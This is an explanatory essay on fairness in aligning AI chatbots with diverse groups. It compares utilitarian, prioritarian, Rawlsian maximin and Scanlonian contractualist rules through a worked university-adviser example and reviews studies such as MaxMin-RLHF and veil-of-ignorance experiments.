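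Otsuka and Voorhoeve measure welfare so that she should be indifferent between these treatments when choosing for her own sake. They think a stranger acting for her may be indifferent too. But if a prioritarian values welfare by its square root, the treatment for the severe condition adds 1.31 if she needs it, while the other adds 0.62 if she needs that one. The prioritarian therefore has to favour the first, even though nobody else is involved. If half of a large group were certain to develop the severe condition and the other half the less severe one, many people would favour treating the severe condition, because those patients could complain that the others were already better off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that prioritarians overlook the difference between one person's possible futures and the lives of separate people.

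Parfit replied in 2012 that we may have reason to favour the treatment for the severe condition even when only one person is affected. Adler reaches the same verdict by scoring each possible outcome and then averaging the scores. Accepting this verdict means rejecting unanimity about gambles, one of Harsanyi's premises, because the prioritarian prefers one treatment when the only person affected is indifferent between the two.

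Someone could instead apply *f* to each person's expected welfare. The two treatments then tie, but the rule can favour an option that is certain to lead to an outcome it ranks as worse. Suppose Ann and Bob can either have 40 each for certain or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 100 and which gets nothing. The toss gives each of them an expected welfare of 50. With square roots, the toss scores 14.1 and the certain option 12.6, so the rule favours the toss. But however the coin lands, the outcome scores only 10.

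Zhong and colleagues use the second approach, averaging each group's reward over all prompts before applying Nash welfare. This is reasonable for someone who uses a chatbot thousands of times, since her good and bad answers may balance out, but it is less reassuring for a student who asks one important question and gets a bad answer.

### Does utilitarianism already favour the poor?

Utilitarians can argue that they don't need to give the poor extra weight, because money and other resources usually do more good for people who have less. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, an extra £1,000 does almost five times as much good for someone on £10,000 a year as for someone on £50,000. A utilitarian with a small grant fund would therefore give it to poor students first, while counting everyone's welfare equally.

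She may also suspect that prioritarians have counted the same fact twice. We are used to thinking that a pound matters less to the rich, and we might wrongly apply that intuition to welfare. In a 2001 study, Joshua Greene and Jonathan Baron found that people treated units of utility, like money, as worth less to those who already had more. This result raises doubts about some prioritarian intuitions, though people's answers may also have reflected what they really believed about utility.

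But the reply doesn't settle the choice between B and C. The students' figures measure welfare, so they already include any extra good a grant does for someone with little money, and B still has the higher total.

Resources do not always do the most good for the people who are worst off. Amartya Sen described a disabled person who gets half as much welfare as someone else from any given income. A utilitarian dividing a fixed sum between them would give the disabled person less. A student with a severe reading disability might gain little from a costly change to the chatbot, while the same money would bring a larger total benefit to students who are already doing well. A utilitarian would spend the money on those students, but a prioritarian would make the change for the disabled student if she were badly off enough that her smaller gain counted for more.

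## Should the worst-off person or group decide?

Giving more and more weight to the worse off eventually leads to maximin, which picks version D of the university's chatbot over C. Compared with C, D gives the 80 richer students 1,360 fewer points in total and the 20 poorer ones only 40 more. Maximin would still pick D if there were 80 million richer students and only one poorer one.

The philosopher John Rawls made this way of thinking famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he was asking a much larger question than which chatbot a university should use.

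### The original position

Rawls asks which principles rational people would choose for their society if they had to agree on them behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, social position or talents. He calls this imagined situation the *original position*. The people in it want to do well for themselves and their descendants, but they cannot tailor the principles to their own circumstances, so Rawls regards whatever they agree on as fair.

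He argues that they would agree on two principles, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes his later wording of them. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they come with positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". This last condition is the *difference principle*. Rawls ranks the liberties first, fair opportunity second and the difference principle last, so a government may not take away some people's votes to make the poor richer.

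Rawls's difference principle compares people's shares of *primary goods*, not their welfare or how many of their preferences are satisfied. Primary goods include income, wealth, opportunities and the social conditions for self-respect, which Rawls thinks people need whatever else they want from life. He also compares lifetime prospects under a society's main institutions, rather than the results of single interactions. For example, he would ask whether the tax and school systems give unskilled workers the best prospects they could have, not whether a worker liked a particular letter from the tax office. A developer who picks the reply that the least satisfied users like best therefore shares little with Rawls beyond a focus on the worst-off.

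Philosophers also disagree about whether his principles apply to private companies. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some hold that the principles govern only institutions with legal power to coerce people, while others judge by how profound an institution's effects are. On the second view, the case for applying the principles is much stronger for a system that helps a state decide who gets bail than for one that drafts emails.

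### Maximin, leximin and equality

Maximin ranks options only by the score of the worst-off, so it ranks two options as equal when that score is the same. Suppose the university's programmers produce a version E that gives each richer student 60 and each poorer student 44. E is 15 points better than D for 80 people and worse for nobody, but maximin ranks the two as equal. *Leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the second worst-off person under each option, then the third, and so on. The first 20 comparisons between D and E are ties. The 21st is between a student with 45 under D and a student with 60 under E, so leximin ranks E higher.

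Neither rule gives equality any weight for its own sake. Leximin ranks E above D even though the gap between the groups is 16 points under E and only 1 under D. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has a reason to prefer D, although she may think the extra welfare under E outweighs it.

Parfit called this the *levelling-down objection*. In one of his examples, an egalitarian of this kind has to say that blinding everyone who can see would be in one way better, even if it did nothing for the blind. Larry Temkin, who defends equality, accepts this implication but rejects the assumption that something can be good in some respect only if it is good for somebody. For example, many people think it would be bad if the wicked flourished and saints suffered, even if correcting this would benefit nobody.

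Temkin's reply makes the egalitarian view coherent, but it will not persuade people who see nothing good in the blinding. A defender of maximin or leximin can avoid the argument altogether. Her difficulty is that the richer students lose 1,360 points under D.

### Harsanyi's criticism and Rawls's reply

Decision theorists had used maximin for choices under uncertainty before Rawls applied it to justice. The rule is to judge each option by its worst possible outcome. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argues that no sensible person lives this way. Suppose you have two job offers, a dull one in New York, where you live, and an excellent one in Chicago that you can take only by flying there tomorrow. The plane might crash, so under maximin you should stay in New York, however small the risk and however much better the Chicago job. By the same reasoning,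 you should never cross a street. Harsanyi thinks rational people in the original position would maximise expected utility instead, as his own observer does.

Harsanyi then considers a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says that under the difference principle the doctor must treat the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. This is not quite fair to Rawls. Whoever misses the drug dies at once, so if the patients are the same age and we judge people by how their lives turn out, the worst-off person does equally badly either way. Under leximin, we would then compare the survivors and save the patient who could live for decades.

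Harsanyi's next example is harder to answer. A society can spend its surplus on advanced teaching for a gifted mathematician who longs for it, or on training that might teach a person with a severe cognitive disability to tie his shoelaces. The disabled person is worse off either way, so maximin requires the training. Maximin would also require an expensive treatment that helped him very slightly, even if paying for it meant denying higher education to any number of brilliant students. Choosing D over C is a milder case of the same kind.

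Rawls knew that his principle had such implications and defended them with Kant's rule that we should never treat people merely as means. He thought that passing over one person because another could benefit more would break that rule. Harsanyi answers that refusing someone a resource he had no prior claim to is different from using him. If losing out did turn a person into a mere means, the mathematician would have the stronger complaint, since he gives up something important for the sake of something minor. Harsanyi's reply seems right, and if so, the appeal to Kant does little to defend these implications.

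Rawls's better reply was to limit the rule's scope. In "Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion" (1974), he wrote that it was not meant for small-scale questions, such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students, so he would not have told our university to choose D. He also assumed, as a first step, that everyone's abilities fall within a normal range, which excludes the disabled person in Harsanyi's examples. That assumption removes the counterexample, but it also means the theory does not cover some of the people who most need such a theory.

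The flight to Chicago is not a close parallel to the original position either. A traveller knows that crashes are rare, while Rawls's parties have no basis for estimating their chances and choose once for their whole lives. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that neither man has simply made a mistake in decision theory. Rawls omits probabilities to represent people as autonomous and as owing one another terms that each could accept in return, while Harsanyi assigns equal probabilities to represent an impersonal concern for everybody. On this reading, arguments about how much risk a rational person would take cannot settle who is right.

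### Choosing statements for a divided group

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to apply these ideas to AI. Researchers at DeepMind recruited 3,211 people in Britain and put them into groups of four or five. The members of each group wrote short opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, used the opinions to generate 16 statements that the group might endorse. A reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each statement, and an adjustable welfare function combined the predictions to choose one. The members then rated the chosen statement on a seven-point scale.

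The system worked fairly well when it chose the draft with the highest average predicted agreement. On questions that had divided a group, one of its statements won at least mild agreement from every member 41 per cent of the time. It also served each group's least satisfied member better than simpler versions of the model did.

Bakker and colleagues then compared three rules for choosing drafts: the highest average, the highest product (Nash welfare) and the highest minimum. They found no reliable differences in average or minimum agreement. In the one comparison that stood out, drafts chosen by the average pleased the least satisfied member more than drafts chosen by the minimum, even though the minimum rule should have done most for that member.

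They suggest that the rules tended to favour the same outcomes, because even choosing by the average raised agreement among dissenters. Choosing by the average and choosing by the minimum give different results only when there is a draft that most people love but someone dislikes, and a model trained on well-rated compromises may rarely write such a draft. It is as if the university had considered 16 versions that all resembled C. The minimum also depends on a single predicted score, so one bad prediction can change the choice, whereas errors partly cancel out in an average. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about cases where the interests of the majority and the minority conflict.

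The researchers sometimes withheld one or two members' opinions from the model without telling the group. Those members rated their agreement with the resulting statements about half a point lower than everyone else did, but their ratings of the statements' writing quality hardly changed. In these small groups, whether an opinion was included seems to have mattered more than the rule for combining opinions.

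### Choosing a principle from behind a veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, asked people to choose the principle itself. Across five studies, 2,508 participants in Britain played a game in which four players harvested trees for a small bonus. Some players had much denser fields than others. An AI assistant could either help the players who started out most disadvantaged or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose between the two principles before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

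In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as without it. That estimate came from a small sample. The odds ratio fell to 2.6 in a larger repeat and to 2.2 in a version where people moved a character around a field in real time. Most people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off.

The researchers later gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged, and had benefited from it, now had a good field and a selfish reason to switch. In this group, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. Most people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and were then given a poor field abandoned their principle, whether or not they had first chosen behind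 the veil.

Rawls predicted that people would favour the worst-off, and Harsanyi that they would maximise the total, so this result seems to support Rawls. Participants' reasons also fit his account better than an explanation based on risk aversion. Whether they mentioned fairness accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil in the first study, compared with 6.5 per cent for their attitudes to risk. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that results like these cannot settle which principle is right.

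The wording about disadvantaged players may have prompted some of the concern for fairness, since the veil had no significant effect when the researchers replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B" but still showed bar charts of the results. People also had only two principles to choose from, and neither was a mixed rule. In earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, many groups preferred to guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the average. With a minimum of 40 points, that rule would give the students C.

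A veil can even push people in the opposite direction. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman found in 2019 that people who imagined having an equal chance of being anyone involved became more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. The veil's effect depends on what people behind it have to decide and whether they are told the odds.

### Training for the group that does worst

By 2024, researchers were building the maximin rule into RLHF. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first set out to prove that a single reward model must fail some groups. Suppose 80 per cent of labellers belong to a majority that prefers one response to another 90 per cent of the time, and the other 20 per cent belong to a minority that prefers it only 20 per cent of the time. The pooled data show a preference of 76 per cent. That is 14 points from the majority's true figure and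 56 points from the minority's, so the minority's error is four times as large. In general, when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the distance between the pooled reward's weights *φ*\* and those of group *u* is at least

$$\lVert \phi^*-\phi_u^*\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data, ε measures how much its preferences stand out from the other groups', and *D* limits the size of the features. A small and unusual group therefore gets a reward model that fits it badly. Chakraborty and colleagues derive a similar lower bound on how much reward the group loses compared with a chatbot trained for it alone. Their proof squares the distance without squaring the whole of the bound above, so the exact formula is unreliable, but the loss should still grow as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

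They call this an impossibility result, which overstates it. If groups want different things, any shared chatbot, including one trained by maximin, will serve at least one group worse than a chatbot trained for that group alone. For example, D gives the richer students 25 points fewer than A, their favourite. The result is a reason to learn each group's preferences separately, but it doesn't settle how to trade them off.

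The method starts without data on who belongs to which group. The developer picks a number of groups and gives each a reward model. The algorithm assigns every person to the model that best predicts her choices, refits each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It then trains the chatbot in small steps, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and adjusting the chatbot to raise that average, with the usual penalty for drift.

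In a small test, 80 per cent of simulated users wanted film reviews to be positive and 20 per cent wanted them short. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the maximin method produced positive, short ones. In a larger test, GPT-4 was instructed to play users with opposite preferences, such as for answers a young child could follow or answers only a PhD student could. With equal numbers from both groups, a pooled reward model predicted the second group's choices 70 per cent of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the figure fell to 42 per cent, worse than guessing.

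The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's instructions, preferred the trained chatbot's answers to those of the model it started from.

| Majority / minority instruction | Ordinary RLHF, 10 to 1 | Maximin method |
|---|---|---|
| For a child / for a PhD student | 55.1% / 45.1% | 57.5% / 60.0% |
| Concise / very informative | 54.0% / 46.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 56.0% / 45.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

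The minority did 10 to 15 points better under the maximin method, and the majority lost nothing. With only 50 test prompts, two points equal one answer, so the majority's small gains mean little. It is odd that one chatbot could please both groups when their instructions were nearly opposite, but GPT-4's judgments may have reflected general quality as well as obedience to the instructions. Either way, the experiment did not test the hard case, in which helping the worst-off group makes everyone else much worse off.

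Later researchers have mostly made such methods more efficient and flexible. Zhong and colleagues, whose method can maximise the lowest group's reward as well as Nash welfare, describe several of these developments. Xiong and Singh (2025) made it more efficient to try different welfare functions, and Wang and co-authors (2025) combined models already trained for different preferences. Lee and co-authors (2026) let preferences vary with a user's circumstances instead of sorting people into fixed groups. Several of the DeepMind researchers also returned to group statements in 2024 with a system called the Habermas Machine. It predicts how each person would rank the drafts and combines the rankings by a voting method, so it no longer has to compare how strongly different people agree.

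### Who is worst off?

Applying maximin requires knowing which group has the lowest welfare, and preference comparisons don't show this. If each group has its own reward model, the developer's choice of a zero point for each group's scores can therefore determine which option wins.

Suppose the university correctly measures every difference in the students' welfare but has to decide where each group's zero lies. The table gives the lower of the two groups' scores for each version.

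| Where each group's score is zero | A | B | C | D | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a welfare of zero | 5 | 20 | 42 | 44 | D |
| At the group's average over the four versions | −22.75 | −7.75 | 0.5 | −16.5 | C |
| At the group's welfare under B | −15 | 0 | −7 | −24 | B |
| At the group's welfare under A | 0 | −1 | −8 | −25 | A |

The students' comparisons fit all four rows equally well. The last two rows are particularly worrying because measuring gains and losses from the current system would keep whichever of the four versions the university started with, even though it sounds like a neutral choice. Every change from A makes the richer students at least slightly worse off than they are now, so they become the "worst-off group" and maximin selects A.

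The result of maximin also depends on the scale of each group's scores. If the richer students choose half as consistently as the poorer ones, their fitted scores will be half as large. Even with both zeros in the right place, the richer students would then appear to have 31 points under C and 22.5 under D, and maximin would pick C to protect them.

Rawls's use of primary goods suggests a way around some of this. If the university identifies the poorer students by income and is confident that they are worse off under every version, it needs only their ranking of the versions. It can get that ranking from ordinary comparisons, provided the students understand what is good for them. The university would still have to accept that the richer students' losses don't matter unless those students end up worse off than the poorer ones.

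Someone also has to define the groups. Zhong and colleagues take the groups, their weights and the acceptability of their preferences as given. The method of Chakraborty and colleagues finds groups in the data, but it sorts people by how they answer rather than by how well off they are. A poor student who prefers the list of loans because she has never heard of the hardship grant would be grouped with richer students, and the group's average would hide her low welfare.

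Smaller groups would make the worst-off person easier to find but the welfare estimates noisier. Suppose 20 groups all have a true welfare of 50, and the developer's estimates are typically off by about 5 points. The lowest of the 20 estimates will then be about 41 on average, and training will favour that group only because the developer underestimated its welfare. A group that is hard to please causes a different problem. If 1 per cent of users are unhappy whenever a chatbot treats a religious minority politely, their score may stay at the bottom, and training under maximin will keep adjusting the chatbot to suit them.

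People who know the rule can also gain by claiming to be worse off than they are. If the richer students each understate their well-being by 30 points under every version, maximin picks C instead of D. At 50 points it picks B, and at 66 it picks A, their favourite. These claims wouldn't change the utilitarian ranking, because they lower every version's total by the same amount. People could still manipulate that ranking by exaggerating how much they prefer one version to another.

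Zhong and colleagues assume in their analysis that people answer honestly. They report that Kleine Buening and co-authors (2025) studied rules of this kind, including the one Zhong and colleagues proposed, and found that people can sometimes do better by lying. A developer can reduce the gain from lying, but the same work shows that this may lead to a worse result for the group when everyone is honest.

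## Should one person's objection be able to defeat a majority preference?

Maximin gives no weight to what a richer student loses under version D of the adviser, as long as she stays better off than the poorer students. She can object under contractualism, which asks whether we could justify a rule to each person it affects and compares people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up. One student's objection can then defeat something that thousands of others prefer, if it is stronger than any of their individual objections to an alternative. This requires some way to judge how strong an objection is, and how much a person wants something is a poor guide.

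### Strong preferences and strong claims

In *Preference and urgency*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975) distinguished two kinds of standard for comparing what a policy does for different people. A subjective standard relies only on the preferences of the people affected, while an objective one relies at least partly on something else. He argued that our judgements about what people owe each other seem to follow an objective standard.

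Scanlon gave the example of a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man wants the monument more than the food, but his claim on strangers for help with the monument is weaker than a claim for help in getting enough to eat. Scanlon calls the strength of such a claim its *urgency*. In *Well-Being and Objectivity*, Wisniewski (2011) reads Scanlon as holding that what we owe strangers depends on how urgent their needs are, not on how strongly they desire something.

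This goes further than the complaint that labels are poor evidence of welfare. A developer could record the man's preferences perfectly, including their intensity, and still not know what anyone owes him. Suppose one student would skip meals to finish her film and wants the adviser to specialise in arts funding. Another only mildly wants to hear about the hardship grant, which would pay her rent, because she doesn't expect to get it. A system that weighted answers by intensity would favour the film-maker.

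A utilitarian can agree with Scanlon so far, because his appeal to urgency is an objection to one way of measuring what matters to people, not to adding up their gains. If she measures welfare by health, housing and the like, she can give the second student's rent more weight than the first student's film and still add up everyone's gains.

It also has difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes critics who call needs a "false currency", because a claim to need something always refers to some further end. The student needs the grant to stay at university, and someone has to explain why that end matters more than a film. Scanlon himself thought the reasons for using an objective standard seemed inconclusive and possibly circular. A developer that ranks other people's needs may also be imposing its own values, which counting votes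 was supposed to avoid.

### Reasonable rejection

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it breaks any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject "as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement". To test a principle, we work out how it would affect people in each position and what reasons they would have to object, then do the same for the alternatives. Someone can reasonably reject the principle if her objection to it is stronger than anyone's objection to at least one alternative.

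In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match has an hour left. If the interruption lowers each viewer's welfare by a hundredth of a point and another hour of shocks lowers Jones's by 100 points, a utilitarian would leave him there if more than 10,000 people were watching. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer's objection is nearly as strong as his.

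We can try a simple form of this test on the student adviser. We measure each student's objection to a version of the adviser by how much worse off she would be with it than with the version that is best for her.

| Version | Richer student's loss | Poorer student's loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 39 | 39 |
| B | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 25 | 0 | 25 |

C wins because the largest loss any student suffers under it is smaller than under any other option. The number of students makes no difference, so adding more of the richer students could change a utilitarian's choice but not this one. This rule also avoids the result that made maximin hard to accept, because a richer student's loss of 25 points counts against D even though she would still be slightly better off than a poorer student.

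### What the simple model leaves out

The model's answer can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose someone proposes a version F that gives each richer student 100 and each poorer student nothing. F loses, because it would leave a poorer student 44 points below her best version. But a richer student can now complain that C leaves her 38 points below F, while B leaves her only 31 below it, so the model switches from C to B. A group could therefore gain by proposing extravagant options for itself. Comparing versions two at a time avoids the problem here, since a richer student loses 7 points if C replaces B and a poorer student loses 22 if B replaces C, whether or not F exists. (With three or more groups, such comparisons can go round in a circle.)

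The model also treats every objection as a loss of welfare. In *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) denies that all reasons for rejecting a principle take this form. In the case of the club whose members want to exclude ten applicants, the model favors admission however many members there are, because each applicant has more at stake than any one member. But it would favor exclusion if a single member's contempt were so intense that he would lose more welfare from admission than an applicant would from exclusion. Scanlon's test requires principles that people can justify to one another, and one man's contempt for the applicants gives them no reason to accept their exclusion.

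Scanlon also doubts that one measure of well-being can serve a person choosing how to live, a friend trying to help her and a moral argument about what people owe each other. Someone may have good reason to become an artist or a labour organiser even if it makes her life go less well, and her friends may have reason to help her. What would make her life go well also depends on the aims she adopts, which are partly her responsibility, but a rule for people in general has to apply before anybody knows those aims.

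One solution he considers is to base principles on specific opportunities and kinds of help that everyone has reason to want. For the adviser, these might include an honest account of the aid a student qualifies for, privacy for what she tells the chatbot, and no pressure to borrow. A developer could check for all three without giving anyone a welfare score out of 100.

Finally, Scanlon's test applies to general principles, whereas the model compares the results of a single choice. This difference matters when a choice involves risk. If millions of people ask a chatbot medical questions, its mistakes will eventually kill someone, and that person's loss is greater than the benefit to any other user. If we compared only final losses, that person could veto the service and, by the same reasoning, air travel. Scanlon answers that we can demand reasonable precautions, but that people could reject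 a principle forbidding every risk of serious harm because it would restrict their lives too much. This is sensible, but a developer still has to work out how many precautions are enough.

### Do the numbers ever count?

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), the philosopher John Taurek imagined having a dose of medicine that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin. He argued that nobody suffers the loss of five lives, because each person loses only their own. Most people find this hard to believe, but someone who refuses to add up claims struggles to explain why it is wrong.

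Scanlon replies that additional people act as tie-breakers. Suppose only Ann and Bob need the medicine and we can save only one of them. Their claims are equally strong. Now suppose we could save Carla along with Bob. If we still treated the choice as a tie, we would be deciding as if Carla did not exist, and she could reasonably reject a principle that gives her life no weight. Her claim therefore breaks the tie in Bob's favour, and Scanlon says this does not require adding her claim to Bob's.

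Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that this indirectly adds claims together. Carla's claim is no stronger than Ann's, so it can change the decision only if we consider it together with Bob's.

Tie-breaking also doesn't cover harms that are close but unequal, such as one person's death and a thousand people's paralysis. Scanlon suggested that numbers may count when the smaller harm is serious enough to be relevant to the larger one. Paralysis is relevant to death in this way, but missing a football match is not relevant to an hour of electric shocks. This seems right, but it makes the students' case uncertain again. If 7 points are close enough to 22, the richer students' larger combined loss may decide the matter, and the university would then make the same choice as a utilitarian.

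Parfit suggests revisions to Scanlon's view in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*. He argued elsewhere that utilitarians go wrong about people like Jones because they ignore how badly off he is, not because they add benefits together. But giving extra weight to the worse off only raises the number of World Cup viewers needed to outweigh Jones. If his pain counted 50 times as much, it would take 500,000 viewers instead of 10,000, and far more people than that watch a match. A popular chatbot also has enough users for this problem to arise.

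### A veto for authors

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two reasons for letting copyright holders veto a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, even if most users would enjoy it. The first, which follows Scanlon, is that people who respect each other must take claims of intellectual ownership seriously. The second is that everyone would prefer a veto once they understood its benefits and drawbacks. A utilitarian could accept the second reason, for instance because fewer people would write stories if a chatbot provided them for free.

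Under Scanlon's test, a person can reasonably reject a proposal only for a reason that stands up against other people's, whereas someone with a veto can block it for a bad reason or none. The rule that gives authors a veto therefore has to pass the test itself. Suppose an author earns a modest living from a collection of stories and the chatbot reproduces the whole book on request. She loses her income if this is allowed, while each reader only has to buy or borrow a copy if it isn't. Her objection is stronger than any single reader's, even if there are ten million readers.

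The same author would be obstructive if she used her veto to stop the chatbot from summarising her plots for a hostile review. Critics and their readers have a strong interest in open discussion of books, and she has no good claim to be free of criticism. A publisher would also be obstructive if it refused to let a blind customer's chatbot read aloud a book she had already bought, when the reading would not reduce its sales.

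In other cases, the answer depends on the objection. If an author objects that she loses income, a rule making the developer pay her a fair price would address that, and she couldn't reasonably insist on a ban just to raise the price. If she objects to a machine writing new stories under her name, payment may not be enough.

Such arguments risk being circular. If the question is whether the law should let an author control copies of her stories, she can't defend copyright by saying that the stories belong to her. Scanlon thinks an argument for a principle must not assume that principle, but need not avoid all moral ideas. The author can appeal to her income, her years of work and her interest in how her words appear, which don't depend on what the law says.

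A veto is also easier to defend when a developer can respect it without much effect on anyone else. If one author refuses, the developer can block requests for her stories without changing the rest of the chatbot. But if any one of the 100 students could veto a version of the shared adviser, they might all end up without one.

### Negotiating rules for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to extend this approach to AI in general. They propose that the people affected by a system should negotiate standards for its role, and that developers should align it with those standards. An assistant might have to avoid harmful language, for example, while a self-driving car has to follow the rules of the road. People could negotiate separately about each system or agree in advance on standards for a whole class of systems.

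They think this has practical advantages over maximising everyone's preferences. It doesn't require any company to be unusually benevolent, because self-interested parties can benefit from a bargain. A system also has less to learn, since it needs to follow a limited set of rules instead of inferring everything people want. And the public can more easily join a debate about general rules than one about the details of training.

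Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, in a 2024 paper on alignment as the fair treatment of claims, similarly argue that developers should align systems with principles that come from a fair process. They think people with different values are owed a justification for how a chatbot treats them, so it isn't enough for a company to decide that its chatbot should be helpful, honest and harmless.

This would change what developers ask people. The university might show students four rules for when the adviser should mention the hardship grant, instead of asking which of two replies is better. It would ask which rules they could accept if applied to everyone, and what they would object to in the others. A richer student might say that she prefers rule A but could accept B or C, and that D makes the advice she needs hard to find. A poorer student might say that under A she would never hear about the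 grant. The university could then look for a rule that answers both objections, such as having the adviser mention the grant briefly and give details to anyone who asks.

Ordinary preference data leave out people's reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two communities that disagree about online speech. One argues that free speech helps people find the truth, and the other that dignity and safety come first. They could debate those reasons and perhaps revise them, but a preference ranking records only that one group puts free speech first and the other puts it second. Edelman and colleagues favour richer models of values, including contractualist ones, though they say such models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

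Asking about rules doesn't remove the problem of low expectations. A poorer student who has never had much help may say she could accept A. Someone else may refuse every rule but his favourite. The developer has to assess whether people have good reasons for what they accept and reject, which takes more judgement than counting votes.

AI companies have already run some exercises of this kind. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They kept the rules that had support across groups of voters who tended to disagree, and trained a model to follow them. OpenAI funded ten teams that year to experiment with democratic input. In 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its rules for its models. In each case, the company decided what to ask and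 what to do with the answers, so participants could persuade the company but not block its decisions.

People may also agree on a rule's wording but disagree about what it means. Things can go wrong when developers write values down as plain text, and Edelman and colleagues give the example of AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. Everyone might accept a rule against slurs, including the people whose posts it would later remove.

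### What do people think is a fair compromise?

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared a utilitarian rule with one they call contractualist. The contractualist rule, the *Nash product*, multiplies the groups' benefits together and so ranks options the same way as Nash welfare.

Researchers asked American adults on Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform, to imagine that a health department was choosing between three proposals. The proposals differed in how much they would help each of three equally large groups, for example by cutting the cost of a medical visit or adding years to people's lives. In one scenario, one proposal would save two groups $101 per visit and the third group $1, while another would save every group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), and the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). Participants had to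 choose the "best compromise".

The researchers tested 102 people in each of four conditions. Some saw a bar chart whose area represented the sum, some saw a three-dimensional box whose volume represented the product, some saw both, and some saw neither. When the highest sum and the highest product belonged to different proposals, people who saw charts picked the one with the highest product in 67 to 76 per cent of responses, and the one with the highest sum in 11 to 18 per cent. Without charts, the figures were 54 and 17 per cent. Participants also preferred the proposal chosen by the Nash product to those chosen by maximin and by a rule that adds up benefits and subtracts a penalty for inequality.

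People clearly disliked the utilitarian choice in these cases, even when the area chart made its larger total easy to see. But the question may have led them to favour even splits, since that is what many people mean by a compromise. They were also judging as outsiders with nothing to lose. The task was hard without a chart. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42 per cent of participants who had no chart picked it.

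The experiment didn't test Scanlon's view. In the medical visits scenario, each person in the third group loses $50 if the department picks the uneven proposal, and each person in the other two groups loses $50 if it picks the even one. The largest individual loss is the same either way, so the proposals tie under our simple model. If each dollar matters equally to everyone, Scanlon's tie-breaking argument would support the uneven proposal, which is better for more people. The even proposal has the higher Nash product, and most participants favoured it.

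The two rules may also rarely disagree in practice. Moore and colleagues applied them to three existing data sets, including the Moral Machine, and found that they gave different answers in roughly 0.7 to 1.5 per cent of cases. They call these ballpark figures because the result depends on how one turns the data into numbers.

### Deadlock and bargaining power

Real negotiations can fail, so it matters a great deal what happens when they do. Suppose the university already uses A and will replace it only if everybody agrees. The richer students are the majority and do best under A, so a unanimity rule meant to protect minorities would let them keep A indefinitely by refusing to agree to a change.

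Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think deadlock is less of a danger than it looks. If a system affects hardly anyone besides its users, people who disagree can each run their own. They concede that disagreement is more dangerous when a system seriously harms others, but they hope people will at least agree on minimum safety standards to avoid the worst outcomes. They also argue that people will find it easier to agree on rules than on a single scale for comparing everybody's preferences. This is plausible for a rule against helping someone build a bomb, but less so for a rule about what a chatbot should say about abortion, where both sides may prefer no agreement to a compromise.

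People who would do well without a deal also get better deals. Suppose two negotiators, one for each group of students, choose the version that gives the highest product of the two groups' gains, measured from what each group would have without a deal. If both groups would be at 5 without one, the products are 0 for A, 960 for B, 2,109 for C and 1,560 for D, so they choose C. Now suppose the richer students could pay for private advice and would be at 60 without a deal. They would reject D, which gives them less than 60. The products for A, B and C are now 0, 135 and 74, so the negotiators choose B. The poorer students lose 22 points each because the richer students can pay for private advice.

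On a purely self-interested view of contracts, that may be how bargaining is supposed to work. But on Scanlon's version, a richer student's private adviser doesn't give the poorer students a reason to accept B, even though having one makes it easier for her to refuse C. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards Scanlon's view, and add that fair agreement also needs political change, such as democratic bodies with authority over AI systems. Without such change, a company with a popular product will usually have much more power in a negotiation than the people its product affects.

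### Consent that nobody gave

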